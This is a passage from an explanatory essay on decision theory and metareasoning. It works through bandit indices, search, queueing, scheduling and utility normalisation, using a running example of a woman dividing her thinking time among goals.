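In the simplest case, the agent only decides when to stop thinking. If the quality of its answer after $t_e$ seconds is $1 - e^{-kt_e}$ and each second of delay reduces utility by *c*, it should think for $\ln(k/c)/k$ seconds. With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, that is 9.16 seconds, for a net utility of 0.23. If *c* doubles, the agent should think for only 2.23 seconds, and its net utility falls to 0.02.

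Metareasoning can also speed up the solving. In a simple version of Horvitz and Breese's second model, the net utility is

$$1 - \frac{1}{(k_0 + l\,t_m)\,t_e} - c\,(t_m + t_e + t_{mm}),$$

where $k_0$ is the agent's efficiency without metareasoning and *l* is the amount that each minute of metareasoning adds to it. When some metareasoning is worthwhile, the best times are

$$t_m = \frac{1}{l}\left[\left(\frac{l^2}{c}\right)^{1/3} - k_0\right], \qquad t_e = t_m + \frac{k_0}{l}.$$

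Suppose $k_0$ and *l* are both 1 and each minute reduces the woman's utility by 1/27. She should spend two minutes deciding how to compare the flats and three comparing them, which gives a net utility of 0.70 before subtracting anything for $t_{mm}$. Without metareasoning, she would do best to compare them for 5.2 minutes, which gives 0.62. If each minute reduced her utility by 1/8 instead, she should spend one minute deciding and two comparing. If she were already three times as efficient and each minute still reduced her utility by 1/27, she should start comparing at once.

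In the original case, she gains as much from metareasoning as she would lose from a delay of about 2.4 minutes, so using the model is worthwhile only if $t_{mm}$ is shorter than that. Since the answer is a formula, $t_{mm}$ can be very short, but she has to know $k_0$ and *l* already. Horvitz and Breese left measuring such quantities to separate experiments.

### Deciding how to decide

She might also ask whether to use this model at all, which would take time to answer too. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, points out that theorists explain an agent's imperfect choices by the effort of finding better ones, but then assume that the agent has chosen the ideal way of thinking. An agent that cannot easily find the best action may not easily find the best procedure for choosing one either. Adding an ideal procedure for choosing procedures raises the same problem again. *Information-Theoretic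 Bounded Rationality* (2015) makes a similar objection to metareasoning, arguing that the agent should also subtract a penalty for the search it performs at the metalevel.

An endless regress is not always harmful. If each level of thought took a tenth as long as the one below, all the higher levels together would add just over a minute to ten minutes of thinking about the flats. But the agent's conclusions might still keep changing. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, calls a regress harmless if the decision stops changing after some level.

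Mongin also gives an example that never reaches such a level, adapted from a more abstract model in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (Mongin and Walliser, 1988). A firm's best output depends on the wage, and it pays programmers that same wage to work out a rule for choosing its output. Suppose a rule costs more the more outputs it can prescribe. At any given wage, the firm would then do better with a simple rule that always prescribes the best output for that wage. But to choose among these simple rules, it needs a higher-level rule that gives different answers for different wages, and that rule is expensive for the same reason. The problem recurs at every level unless the same output is best at every wage.

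Mongin considers this a significant argument that optimizing can sometimes be positively irrational. The example depends on the wage affecting costs at every level, and he acknowledges that the regress would otherwise behave quite differently.

Lipman argues that the regress does not make theories of optimal thinking inconsistent. In his example, an agent can take $100 or an option that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent could guess, try to compute the answer, or buy a book of algorithms, and it may be unsure how useful the book would be. Lipman starts with a list of the possible actions, adds every procedure for choosing among them, then every procedure for choosing among those procedures, and so on. The theorist constructs this list, so the agent does not have to think through infinitely many levels. Lipman then asks whether the list can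 ever include every way of improving the choice.

Adding levels 1, 2, 3 and so on without end generally does not make the list complete. A procedure that performs a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on through every level does not belong to any single level, so it is missing from the list. Lipman proves that the list becomes complete if the theorist continues far enough with *transfinite* numbers, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The proof assumes a limit on how much any one computation can reveal. Whole-numbered levels are enough if the agent can perform only a limited number of computations, each with finitely many possible results and each depending on a limited number of the agent's uncertainties.

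Once the list is complete, the agent takes the option it perceives as best, and Lipman assumes this last step needs no computation. A theorist can therefore describe an agent with limited powers, without contradiction, as choosing optimally among ways of thinking. This doesn't help the woman divide her hour well, because "optimal" means best as she perceives it, and Lipman allows her perceptions to be totally inaccurate. It also doesn't resolve the problem in Mongin's example, because an agent with a complete list of options can still change its conclusions each time it takes another level of cost into account.

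In practice an agent can stop the regress by always using a fixed rule that takes little computation, such as Horvitz and Breese's formula or the greedy scheme, without deciding each time whether to use it. Stopping there may lose very little, although Mongin is right that a theory of agents who optimize only up to some level is not really a theory of optimization. If a rule's divisions are never more than 2 units of value worse than the best, further metareasoning can gain at most 2 units. The agent can therefore rule out any metareasoning that would use up time worth more than 2 units, without solving the higher-level problem. However, it needs a reliable limit on how badly the rule can do, and tests on one type of problem may not provide a limit for another. In Shperberg and colleagues' tests with diminishing returns, for example, the backward method did very well when the deadlines were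 known, but worse than choosing plans at random when they were not.

### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by applying the standard of optimality to the agent's whole program, instead of to each decision. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, they call a program *bounded optimal* if no other program that the same machine can run would achieve a higher expected utility in the same environment. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and $V(l, M, E)$ is the expected utility of running program *l* on *M* in environment *E*, a bounded-optimal program is

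$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E).$$

Suppose the woman could follow any of three programs on her Sundays. The first divides the hour equally and gains 20 on average. The second spends a minute on a rough formula and gains 26. The third spends fifteen minutes finding the exact best division of the remaining forty-five, and gains 23. The rough formula is the best of the three, even though it sometimes divides the time badly and the exact method never does. Each program's score already reflects the time it spends on metareasoning, because that time is taken from the goals, so no further level of reasoning is needed to account for it.

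Someone still has to find the best program, and that search may be very hard, but the designer can do it once, in advance. If finding the rough formula had reduced the woman's utility by 150, its advantage of 3 a week over the exact method would offset that loss in fifty weeks.

Russell and Subramanian argue that a designer can construct programs that are provably bounded optimal, and describe a class of designs whose best configuration can be found efficiently. They also define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, that may be easier to achieve. Roughly, a program has this property if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as any program on the original machine. Both properties depend on the environment, so a program that is bounded optimal for flats and chess may do poorly once the woman starts learning Portuguese.

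## Goals that keep arriving at known rates

The woman cannot say in March which goals she will have by the summer. But if she knows from past years roughly how often new ones turn up, and how much thought they tend to need, she can plan for them. She can then still use an index to choose what to think about next, even though new goals keep arriving.

### Newcomers and descendants

Whittle (1981), in *Arm-Acquiring Bandits*, proved that an index rule remains optimal when new projects continually appear. Yu (2014), in *On Robust Arm-Acquiring Bandit Problems*, sets out the model. Let $n$ record how many goals are in each possible state, and let $e_u$ stand for a single goal in state $u$. If the agent works on that goal for a minute, it gains $r(u)$, the goal moves to a new state $u'$, and a random batch of new goals $w$ arrives. The most it can expect is therefore

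$$V(n) = \max_u \left\{ r(u) + \gamma\,E\left[V(n - e_u + e_{u'} + w)\right]\right\},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent must know the probabilities of the different batches, and these must stay the same from minute to minute and not depend on what it is working on. As with a fixed list, goals stay frozen while they wait. Solving the equation directly is hopeless for a list that can grow for ever, but the agent can still calculate one number for each state and serve the goal with the highest.

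Those numbers have to take the arrivals into account. Earlier, goal A gained 6 and then 2, goal B gained 1 and then 12, and with a discount factor of 0.9 B came first, with an index of 6.21 against 6. Now suppose that after every minute there is a 50% chance that a message arrives which takes a minute to answer and is worth 20. The woman should always answer messages at once, so she may have to deal with several of them between one minute on B and the next. If gains shrink on average by a factor $b$ between two minutes that she can spend on A or B, then

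$$b = 0.9\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 b\right), \quad\text{so}\quad b = 0.82.$$

With $b$ in place of 0.9, B's ratio falls to 5.95, so A should go first. The messages raise the full indices of both goals by the same amount, which does not affect this comparison. Frequent interruptions disadvantage goals whose rewards come late, just as a higher chance of the session ending did. She needs to know how often messages come, but she can still score A or B without looking at the rest of her list.

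New goals can also come out of old ones. Weiss's *Branching bandit processes* (1988) describes arms that each take some time to pull, pay a reward and then leave a random set of new arms in their place. A priority order of the Gittins kind is optimal here too. Wu and Zhou (2013), in *Open Bandit Processes with Uncountable States and Time-Backward Effects*, write the index of a goal of type $u$ as

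$$M(u) = \sup_{\pi,\,\tau} \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^{D_t} R_t\right]}{1 - E\left[\gamma^{D_\tau}\right]}.$$

$R_t$ is the reward from step $t$, and $D_t$ is the time elapsed before that step begins. The agent starts with only the goal being evaluated and uses the policy $\pi$ to choose among its descendants until the stopping time $\tau$. When every step takes a minute and leaves exactly one goal, this is the ordinary Gittins index divided by $1-\gamma$, which gives the same ranking.

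Suppose a minute spent reading about Lisbon gains the woman 1, and half the time it also gives her a new goal that will gain 20 in a single minute. On its own gain the reading scores 1. With its descendant included, and on the same scale as the Gittins index, it scores

$$\frac{1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac12 \times 20}{1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac12} = 6.90,$$

so without the messages she should do it before either A or B.

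Wu and Zhou's proof allows infinitely many types of goal, even uncountably many, whereas Whittle's assumed a finite number. The usual conditions for an index still apply, and there are three more:

- The agent starts with finitely many goals, and each step produces finitely many more.
- How long a step takes and what it produces depend only on the type of goal, not on anything that happened earlier.

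- Steps cannot become so short that unlimited numbers of them fit into a limited time. A fixed minimum length is enough.

Wu and Zhou also mention a 1988 result by Lai and Ying that the indices with arrivals become equivalent to those without if the system is stable and the discount factor approaches 1. A woman who is in no great hurry and can keep up with new goals as they arrive could therefore keep using the indices that ignore arrivals.

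Knowing the probabilities matters more. Yu considers an adversary who changes the probabilities of how goals develop to hurt the agent, but is penalized for moving them far from the agent's estimates. The goal with the highest index is then not necessarily the best choice. Some optimal policy still abandons each state permanently once its index falls low enough, but this does not determine the order of the remaining goals. Agents that have to learn about each new goal by trying it face a different problem. *Ballooning multi-armed bandits* argues that traditional learning algorithms are no longer the best available when the set of options keeps growing. For instance, if a new option arrives every minute, a rule that starts by trying every option once will never finish that first step.

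### Looking for new goals

So far the new goals have arrived by themselves or as a result of other work. The woman can also look for them by leafing through the evening-class prospectus, but while she does that she isn't thinking about the flats. Fershtman and Pavan (2025), in *Searching for "Arms"*, treat search as another use of the agent's time. In each period the agent either works on something in its *consideration set*, the options it has already found, or gives up some reward to search and receives a random batch of new options.

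They prove that search has its own index, and that the agent should search whenever that index is at least as high as the index of every option it already has. The search index is again the best ratio of discounted reward to discounted time, but it covers the search, the best use of whatever the search brings in, and any further searches.

Suppose a minute of looking loses the woman 1 and has an even chance of finding a pastime that gains 10 a minute from then on. Otherwise she finds one that gains only 2 a minute. The better pastime would be worth 90 after discounting at 0.9, over a discounted time of 9 minutes, so the index of search is

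$$\frac{-1 + \tfrac12 \times 90}{1 + \tfrac12 \times 9} = 8.$$

She should search if her best current goal gains 7 a minute, and keep working on it if it gains 9. Improving the poor finds from 2 to 7 would make no difference, because she would still keep searching rather than settle for one. Fershtman and Pavan show more generally that such improvements can leave the decision to search unchanged.

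The reason this index exists is less obvious than for the others. After a search, the agent must choose how to use what it finds, and problems with that kind of choice inside an arm seldom have an index, as the bandit superprocess showed. This one does because the best way to use the new options is itself an index rule, so it doesn't depend on what else the agent could be doing. The result requires the options to be independent. What a search finds may depend on the results of earlier searches, but not on what the agent has learned by working on particular options. The theorem wouldn't cover the woman's case if a few Portuguese lessons made her more likely to hear about a choir in Lisbon.

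Whether she should ever return to her old goals depends on whether searching gets better or worse with time. If it stays the same or improves, she never needs to go back to a goal she had before a search. That goal's index was no higher than search's when she left it, and it doesn't rise relative to search's afterwards. So she could be right to drop chess from her Sundays for good.

If search gets steadily worse, she puts her old goals on hold instead. Suppose the chance of a good find drops to one in ten after the first search. The next search then has an index of (−1 + 0.1 × 90)/(1 + 0.1 × 9) = 4.21. If an old goal gains 5 a minute, she should search once, because the first search's index of 8 is more than 5. If that search goes badly, she should return to the old goal, because 4.21 is less than 5. She can decide each time as though there were no later searches, which makes the index much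 easier to calculate.

### When a goal is good enough

A simpler case shows why the woman need not search for ever, even with an endless supply of goals. The economist John McCall's model of job search is one form of this case. Heckman (2021), in *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market Turnover*, treats the model as an application of the Gittins index, alongside Weitzman's boxes.

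Suppose the woman wants one new project for the year. Each search costs her $c$ in utility and reveals the worth $X$ of one project, drawn afresh from a known distribution, and she loses nothing else by waiting. Let $z$ be what she can expect from searching in the best way. After each search she takes the better of the project she has found and the prospect of going on, so

$$z = -c + E[\max(X, z)], \quad\text{that is,}\quad c = E[\max(X - z,\, 0)].$$

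The same equation defined the indices of Weitzman's boxes. Here $z$ is her *reservation value*, the lowest worth she should accept. The supply never runs out, so $z$ never changes, and she has no reason to go back to a project she has turned down.

If worth is uniform between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is

$$\int_z^1 (x - z)\,dx = \frac{(1-z)^2}{2}.$$

With a search cost of 0.02, $z = 1 - \sqrt{0.04} = 0.8$. One project in five is worth at least that much, so she will search five times on average. The project she accepts will be worth 0.9 on average, and subtracting 0.10 for the searches leaves 0.8, which equals $z$, as expected.

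There is almost certainly a better option further along, but searching for it would use up more value than it would add. The best allocation can therefore be defined even when the set of goals is unlimited. It would be undefined if searching were free ($c = 0$), because the reservation value would then be 1, which she will never find, and any lower threshold does worse than one slightly above it. The rule also supports Herbert Simon's advice to take the first option that is good enough, and lets her calculate what counts as good enough. Fershtman and Pavan credit Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) with showing that such behaviour is optimal when information is costly.

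For compatible goals the calculation changes, because taking one project does not stop her from taking another. What she gives up by searching is thinking time. Suppose each search takes a minute, each goal she accepts takes ten minutes of thought, and she wants the highest gain per minute over the long run. Call that rate $\lambda$. Ten minutes are worth $10\lambda$ elsewhere, so she should accept a goal only if it is worth at least that much, and

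$$\lambda = E[\max(X - 10\lambda,\,0)] = \frac{(1 - 10\lambda)^2}{2}.$$

The solution is $\lambda = 0.064$, with a threshold of 0.64. She turns down nearly two thirds of the goals she finds and gains about 40% more per minute than if she took them all. If each goal needed 100 minutes, the threshold would rise to 0.87, because a minute's search would be short compared with the time a mediocre goal would take.

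### More goals than time

She cannot always control how many goals arrive. Suppose the urgent goals that arrive each hour need 0.8 hours of thought, and the other goals need 0.3. Under strict priority, she thinks about the others only when nothing urgent is waiting. That leaves 0.2 hours per hour for the others, so their backlog grows by 0.1 hours per hour and reaches 10 hours of thinking after 100 hours.

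No other order would reduce the total, because 1.1 hours of work arrive for each hour available. The order only determines which goals wait. If she takes the non-urgent goals in order of arrival, she eventually reaches each of them, but the wait grows from about 50 hours for a goal that arrives at hour 100 to about 500 for one that arrives at hour 1,000. If she always takes the most valuable first, new goals keep going ahead of the least valuable ones, and a third of the non-urgent work is never done. Some starvation is unavoidable here, so she might as well drop the least valuable goals when they arrive, as she would drop a project below her reservation value.

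The index theorems also hold when goals keep arriving at known rates. They guarantee the largest discounted total, but not that every goal will receive thinking time. That total can be finite even while the backlog grows without limit.

When the load is below 1, every goal gets its turn, but some may wait a long time. Let urgent goals bring 0.6 hours per hour and others 0.3, with random arrivals and thinking times that average an hour (a Poisson process and an exponential distribution, in the standard queueing model). If urgent goals always interrupt the others, they take 2.5 hours on average from arrival to completion. The others take

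$$\frac{1}{(1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.9)} = 25 \text{ hours}.$$

In a single first-come, first-served queue, every goal would take 10 hours on average. A woman who looked only at her non-urgent goals might think she had abandoned them, even though a tenth of her time is free.

Her best order also depends on how much she loses by waiting. If each goal loses a fixed amount per hour until she has dealt with it, she should divide that amount by the hours of thought the goal needs and start with the highest result. An insurance form that loses 3 an hour and needs one hour scores 3, while a tax return that loses 4 an hour and needs two hours scores 2. The total loss is 3 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 15 if she does the form first and 17 if she does the return first. Klimov's algorithm extends this ranking to queues in which finished work can create more work, and *Conservation Laws, Extended Polymatroids and Multi-armed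 Bandit Problems* shows that Klimov's algorithm and Gittins's are special cases of the same algorithm.

### When neither the time nor the question is known

All of this requires probabilities, but an agent without them can still consider its worst-case performance. Suppose the woman's only methods are contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance. Somebody will interrupt her to demand an answer to one of $n$ problems, but she doesn't know when or which one. Bernstein, Finkelstein and Zilberstein (2003), in *Contract Algorithms and Robots on Rays*, study this problem for any number of processors.

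One way to compare schedules is by their *acceleration ratio*. A ratio of 5 means that whenever the agent is interrupted and asked for a solution to any one of the problems, it has already finished a run on that problem lasting at least a fifth of the elapsed time. An agent that knew the moment and the problem in advance could have spent all of that time on a single run. The measure ignores interruptions that come before the agent has finished at least one run on every problem.

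For one processor, the schedule takes the problems in turn and makes each run longer than the previous one by a factor $b$. Suppose the longest finished run on the flats has length $b^i$. The next one on the flats has length $b^{i+n}$, because the other problems come in between. Just before it ends, the elapsed time is close to

$$b^{i+n} + b^{i+n-1} + \dots \approx \frac{b^{i+n+1}}{b-1},$$

so the ratio at the worst moment is $b^{n+1}/(b-1)$. This is smallest when $b = (n+1)/n$, which gives

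$$\frac{(n+1)^{n+1}}{n^n}.$$

| Problems | Each run is longer than the last by a factor of | Acceleration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 9.48 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 28.5 |

With one problem, this is the doubling schedule. With two, she might spend 1 minute on the flats, 1.5 on the chess, 2.25 on the flats, 3.375 on the chess and 5.06 on the flats. If the landlord rings just before that last run ends, 13.2 minutes have passed and her best answer about the flats comes from the 2.25-minute run. The total time is then 5.9 times the length of that run. This ratio approaches 6.75 as the schedule continues.

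Bernstein and colleagues proved their schedule optimal only among those that take the problems in strict rotation with ever longer runs. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, proved that no schedule of any kind does better. They credit the one-processor case to an earlier paper by Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing. Extra processors lower the ratio considerably, and two problems on two processors have a ratio of 4, the same as one problem on one processor.

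Much of the ratio comes from not knowing which problem the interruption will be about. If the woman knew only when it would come, her best protection would be to divide the time equally among the $n$ problems, which gives a ratio of $n$. Not knowing the time either multiplies this by 4 for one problem, 3.375 for two, and close to 2.72 for a very large number. The ratio therefore grows without limit as problems are added. If the list of problems is endless, no single ratio can be guaranteed for all of them, since after $t$ minutes at most $r$ problems can have had $t/r$ minutes each.

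Securing the guarantee also wastes time when she knows more than it requires. For example, if she knows the landlord is much more likely to ring than her opponent, strict rotation spends too much time on the chess. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) lists later work on softer deadlines and on schedules that use predictions.

### Unequal shares for an endless list

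Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, divides computing time unequally among infinitely many candidates. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The candidates are all the computer programs that might produce a solution. The search runs them side by side and gives each $\ell$-bit program $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time. If the programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most 1.

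If a program has share $w$ and would find the solution in $t$ steps on its own, the whole search takes at most about $t/w$ steps to find it, not counting the time for checking. Each program's slowdown factor, $1/w$, is the same however hard the problem is, but it can be arbitrarily large for programs further down the list.

The woman could give her goals fixed shares in the same way, in the order they arrived. With shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, her third goal would get ten minutes of thought after 80 minutes, and her tenth after 10,240 minutes, which is more than seven days without a break. The shares would shrink more slowly if she gave goal $k$ a share of $1/(k(k+1))$. They would still add up to 1, and the tenth goal would get its ten minutes after 1,100 minutes, but the second goal's share would drop from ¼ to ⅙. Any fixed shares for an endless list must approach zero, or they would add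 up to more than 1. Even with the slower decline, the hundredth goal would get ten minutes only after about 70 days.

Under this scheme she would never completely abandon a goal, though it might seem to her that she had. The shares also don't depend on how much the goals are worth. That is reasonable for Levin's purpose, because nobody knows beforehand which program will work, but the woman usually has some idea which goals matter.

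### Preparing for goals that have not arrived

An agent that knows the arrival statistics can act on goals before they arrive. Hubbe, Ruml and colleagues built such a planner in *On-line Anticipatory Planning*. For each available action, it samples several possible futures from the known distribution of goals, finds the best-scoring plan for each future as if every goal in it were already known, and averages the scores. It then takes the action with the best average and repeats the procedure at the next step.

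In one test, an ambulance served a square grid of locations with the hospital in a corner. An ordinary planner, which considered only the patients already waiting, left the ambulance at the hospital after each delivery. The anticipatory planner moved it to the centre and performed better on all three sizes of grid, even when it looked only one step ahead. In another test, a trip to the shop took the same effort however many items were on the list, so it was often better to stay at home until more requests came in. When shopping requests were rare, the two planners did about equally well.

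Both test problems are small. The method also solves each imagined future with full knowledge of it, so it can underestimate how much is lost by having to act before the goals are known. But the shopping example shows that when several goals can share one trip or the same groundwork, the best way to serve a goal can be to delay it until others arrive. The index rules cannot account for this because they assume that goals are independent.

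Hubbe and colleagues' planner can only imagine goals of kinds that its distribution includes. For other goals, the agent can use Horvitz's "unknown" category, to which it assigns a probability and an expected solving time. In the earlier chess example, this category had a probability of 0.1. If the moves it covers need 20 minutes of thought on average, the woman's expected delay without preparation, including the capture and the castling, is

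$$0.6 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 20 = 27.5 \text{ minutes}.$$

With enough idle time she can remove 25.5 of these minutes. The other 2 will remain however long she prepares, because she cannot analyse a move she has not specified. The category still improves her estimates. If she had divided the missing 0.1 between the two known moves in proportion, ten minutes on the capture would have seemed to save 6.7 minutes on average instead of the correct 6.

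She can use the same method to tell whether she is taking on too much. Suppose the goals she plans for add 0.9 hours of thinking to her workload each hour, and her diary for the past year shows that unforeseen goals added another 0.15. Her backlog will then grow by 0.05 hours per hour, although her plans appear to leave a tenth of her time free. This estimate assumes that next year's unforeseen goals will arrive about as often and take about as long as last year's, but it doesn't require her to know what they will be.

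## Goals without a common scale of worth or an upper bound

The woman can tell from counting hours that she has taken on too much, but not which goals to drop. To choose, she has to compare the value of an hour spent on the flats with that of an hour spent on the chess, and every method for maximising total utility has assumed that she can. The proofs assume utilities that share one unit and usually have finite expected values. No proof can establish that a real agent has such utilities, so the evidence on whether one does is mostly arguments and examples.

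### Changing the unit of one goal

Doubling every number in a utility function leaves the preferences it records unchanged. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give an example in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. If Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka, their separate utility functions give no meaning to the claim that her preference is twice as strong as his. The same problem arises for the woman if she has ranked flats against flats and chess moves against chess moves, but never a flat against a chess move.

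The value of computation (VOC) is then in arbitrary units too. In the earlier table, successive minutes would add 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the flats and 8, 7, 2 and 1 to the chess. With two minutes, she should spend one on each. If she doubles the chess figures to 16, 14, 4 and 2, she should spend both minutes on the chess, even though she has not changed her mind about any move.

The effect is most extreme when returns are linear. If each minute on goal *g* adds $k_g$, the total is $\sum_g k_g t_g$, and the best division gives the whole hour to the goal with the largest $k_g$. If a minute on the flats adds 3 and a minute on the chess adds 2.9, she should spend all 60 minutes on the flats. If she makes the chess figures 5% larger, she should spend all 60 on the chess instead.

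She can fix the exchange rate if she has preferences about gambles that involve both goals. For example, if she is indifferent between a sure gain of 3 on the flats and an even chance of gaining 10 or nothing on the chess, 3 flat units are worth 5 chess units. The difficulty remains if she has no such preferences, or if each goal has its own program that reports gains on its own scale.

### Rules that need no common unit

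One way to remove the units is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the gains. With linear returns, this is

$$\sum_g \log(k_g t_g) = \sum_g \log k_g + \sum_g \log t_g.$$

The scales appear only in the first sum, which does not depend on how she divides her time. The marginal return on each goal is now $1/t_g$, so the returns are equal when every goal gets the same time. Each of the *n* goals therefore gets *T*/*n* minutes, whatever the scales.

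This can lose a lot of utility if the goals do have a common unit. The total is then *T* times the average $k_g$ instead of *T* times the largest. With gains of 10, 1 and 1 a minute, an hour yields 240 instead of 600. If all but one of the goals are nearly worthless, she gets only about 1/*n* of the possible total.

The shares also shrink toward zero as *n* grows. Out of an hour, three goals get 20 minutes each, 60 goals get one minute each, and 3,600 goals get one second each. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, she can never drop a goal under this rule to make room for the others. The division also depends on how she counts her goals, because she can give the garden two shares instead of one by listing beans and onions separately.

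Maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the gains, which is John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. Each goal is like a bargainer who gets nothing unless everyone agrees. When returns are not linear, the shares need not be equal. But suppose the woman has only four minutes for her three goals. The allotment gains nothing until its third minute, so at least one goal must gain nothing. Every division then has a product of zero, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

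*Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes Nash's solution as a way of normalising utilities (putting them on one scale) in which each goal's weight depends on all the others. It adds that no efficient method of this general type is immune to lying unless one party dictates the result. Suppose the flats and the chess share four minutes. With the true figures, the largest product is 16 × 15, from two minutes each. If a chess program falsely reports that it achieves nothing in under three minutes, the largest product becomes 10 × 17, and the chess gets three minutes. The program gains time by misreporting the shape of its curve. Multiplying all its figures by a constant would not have changed the split. An honest but mistaken estimate of the shape would have the same effect as the lie.

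Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer *variance normalisation*, which rescales the utility functions so that they all have the same variance over the available options. The woman can divide six whole minutes among her three goals in 28 ways. Across these divisions, the standard deviation of the gains is 7.8 for the flats, 7.1 for the chess and 7.2 for the allotment. After she divides each goal's gains by their standard deviation, the best division is one minute for the flats, two for the chess and three for the allotment. Doubling the chess figures at the start would not have changed this result. If returns are linear, though, the method gives every goal the same slope, so all the divisions tie.

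They developed the method for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, and it aims to give theories "equal say". They show that a simpler method, which equalises the range from the worst option to the best, can go badly wrong. In one example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with limits on how good or bad things can be, and gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying. The ban sorts nearly all options into two classes, so equalising the ranges makes a single lie count as much as the difference between the best and worst possible worlds, and Sophie would have to tell the truth to a murderer at her door.

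Variance normalisation can also give inconsistent advice if she applies it to each decision separately. Take three ways of dividing the hour, in minutes:

| Plan | Flats | Chess | Allotment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Y | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 20 | 40 |

When she compares only two plans, the method gives the difference between them the same weight for every goal, so the plan that is better for two of the three goals always wins. She therefore prefers X to Y (better for the flats and the allotment), Y to Z (better for the flats and the chess), and Z to X (better for the chess and the allotment), so her preferences form a cycle.

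Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid such circles by measuring the spread over every decision the agent might ever face, weighting each by how likely the agent initially thought it was. This also lets some decisions matter more to one goal than to another. They accept that this measure would be much harder to use, and say they are giving a standard of correctness rather than a procedure. But an agent dividing its thinking time needs a procedure, and an open-ended agent cannot list the decisions it might face. They also discuss the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. The same objection applies to goals, since a goal such as tending a row of beans cannot be treated unfairly either.

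A fixed budget of minutes for each goal is easier to use. Even if one goal's figures are far too high, only that goal's minutes can be wasted. But a fixed budget doesn't take into account what the minutes achieve. With two minutes for each goal, the woman gains 16 on the flats and 15 on the chess, but nothing on the allotment, because that plan needs a third minute. Her total is 31, when she could have had 40.

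### Goals that resist comparison

Some goals may have no common scale. Suppose the woman prefers neither a better flat nor a better allotment to the other, and a slight improvement to either one doesn't change that. The two cannot be exactly equal, because then a slight improvement to one would make it the better option. Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a government that must weigh people's wellbeing against damage to the environment, and speculate that normalisation might let it decide even if the two are incommensurable.

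One reply is that she will divide her hour somehow, and that any consistent division implies a rate of exchange. If she gives her last minute to the flats, where it gains 3, when it could have gained 2 on the chess, she is treating 3 flat units as worth at least 2 chess units. If both goals get some time and she can divide it finely, their implied weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{U_2'(t_2)}{U_1'(t_1)}.$$

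This reply needs several conditions:

- She can always choose between two divisions, and her choices never run in a circle.
- She wastes nothing, so no other division would be better for one goal without being worse for another.
- Returns diminish, or she can choose between divisions at random. Suppose each of two goals gains 1 from one minute and 4 from two. With two minutes in all, an even split gives each goal 1, and no other division gives both of them as much. But at any rate of exchange, she would do better to spend both minutes on one goal.
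- To have the same rate on every occasion, she must also satisfy the conditions of expected utility and use the same probabilities for every goal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the philosopher John Broome for a similar point about groups. If people disagree about probabilities, a group's preferences cannot be both coherent and responsive to what all its members want.

The reply doesn't refute incommensurability, because someone who believes in it will reject the first condition. An implied rate may also be unrelated to worth. For example, if the woman always splits her time equally and returns are linear, the implied weight of a chess unit halves whenever she becomes twice as productive at chess.

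She may be free to choose among many rates, but she does better by keeping to one than by changing it from week to week. She can see this without comparing the goals. Suppose each minute gains 3 on the flats and 2 on the chess this Sunday, and 2 on the flats and 3 on the chess next Sunday. If she splits the hour equally on both Sundays, she gains 150 on each goal. If she spends this Sunday on the flats and next Sunday on the chess, she gains 180 on each. The equal split is worse for both goals, as long as a unit of each goal means the same in both weeks.

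### A goal whose worth has no limit

Even with an agreed unit, one goal can take all the time if its possible worth has no upper bound. Suppose the woman has an idea for an invention, and the *n*th minute of thinking about it has a probability of $2^{-n}$ of revealing a payoff of $4^n$. The expected gain from that minute is $2^{-n} \times 4^n = 2^n$, so each minute has twice the expected gain of the one before.

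| Minute | Chance of a payoff | Size of the payoff | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 million | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 in 1 million | about 1.1 trillion | about 1 million |

Suppose her other goals never gain more than 1,000 a minute, and the first nine minutes on the invention have revealed nothing. If she maximises expected utility, she must spend the tenth minute and every later one on the invention, leaving no time for her other goals. The chance that any of those minutes reveals a payoff is less than 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + … = 1/512, or under 0.2%.

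Discounting prevents this only if the discount factor is below one half. With a factor of 0.9, the expected gain still grows 1.8-fold each minute, so the invention's Gittins index is infinite. The limit that Hay and colleagues prove for the average number of computations doesn't help either. Perfect information is worth 2 + 4 + 8 + … here, which is infinite, so the limit allows any amount of thinking.

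There is also no best time to give up. If each minute subtracts *c* from the value, a plan to stop after *N* minutes is worth $2^{N+1} - 2 - cN$ on average, and once *N* is large enough, a longer plan is always better. But she has to stop at some point to use anything she has found.

### Positions on tiny chances of huge payoffs

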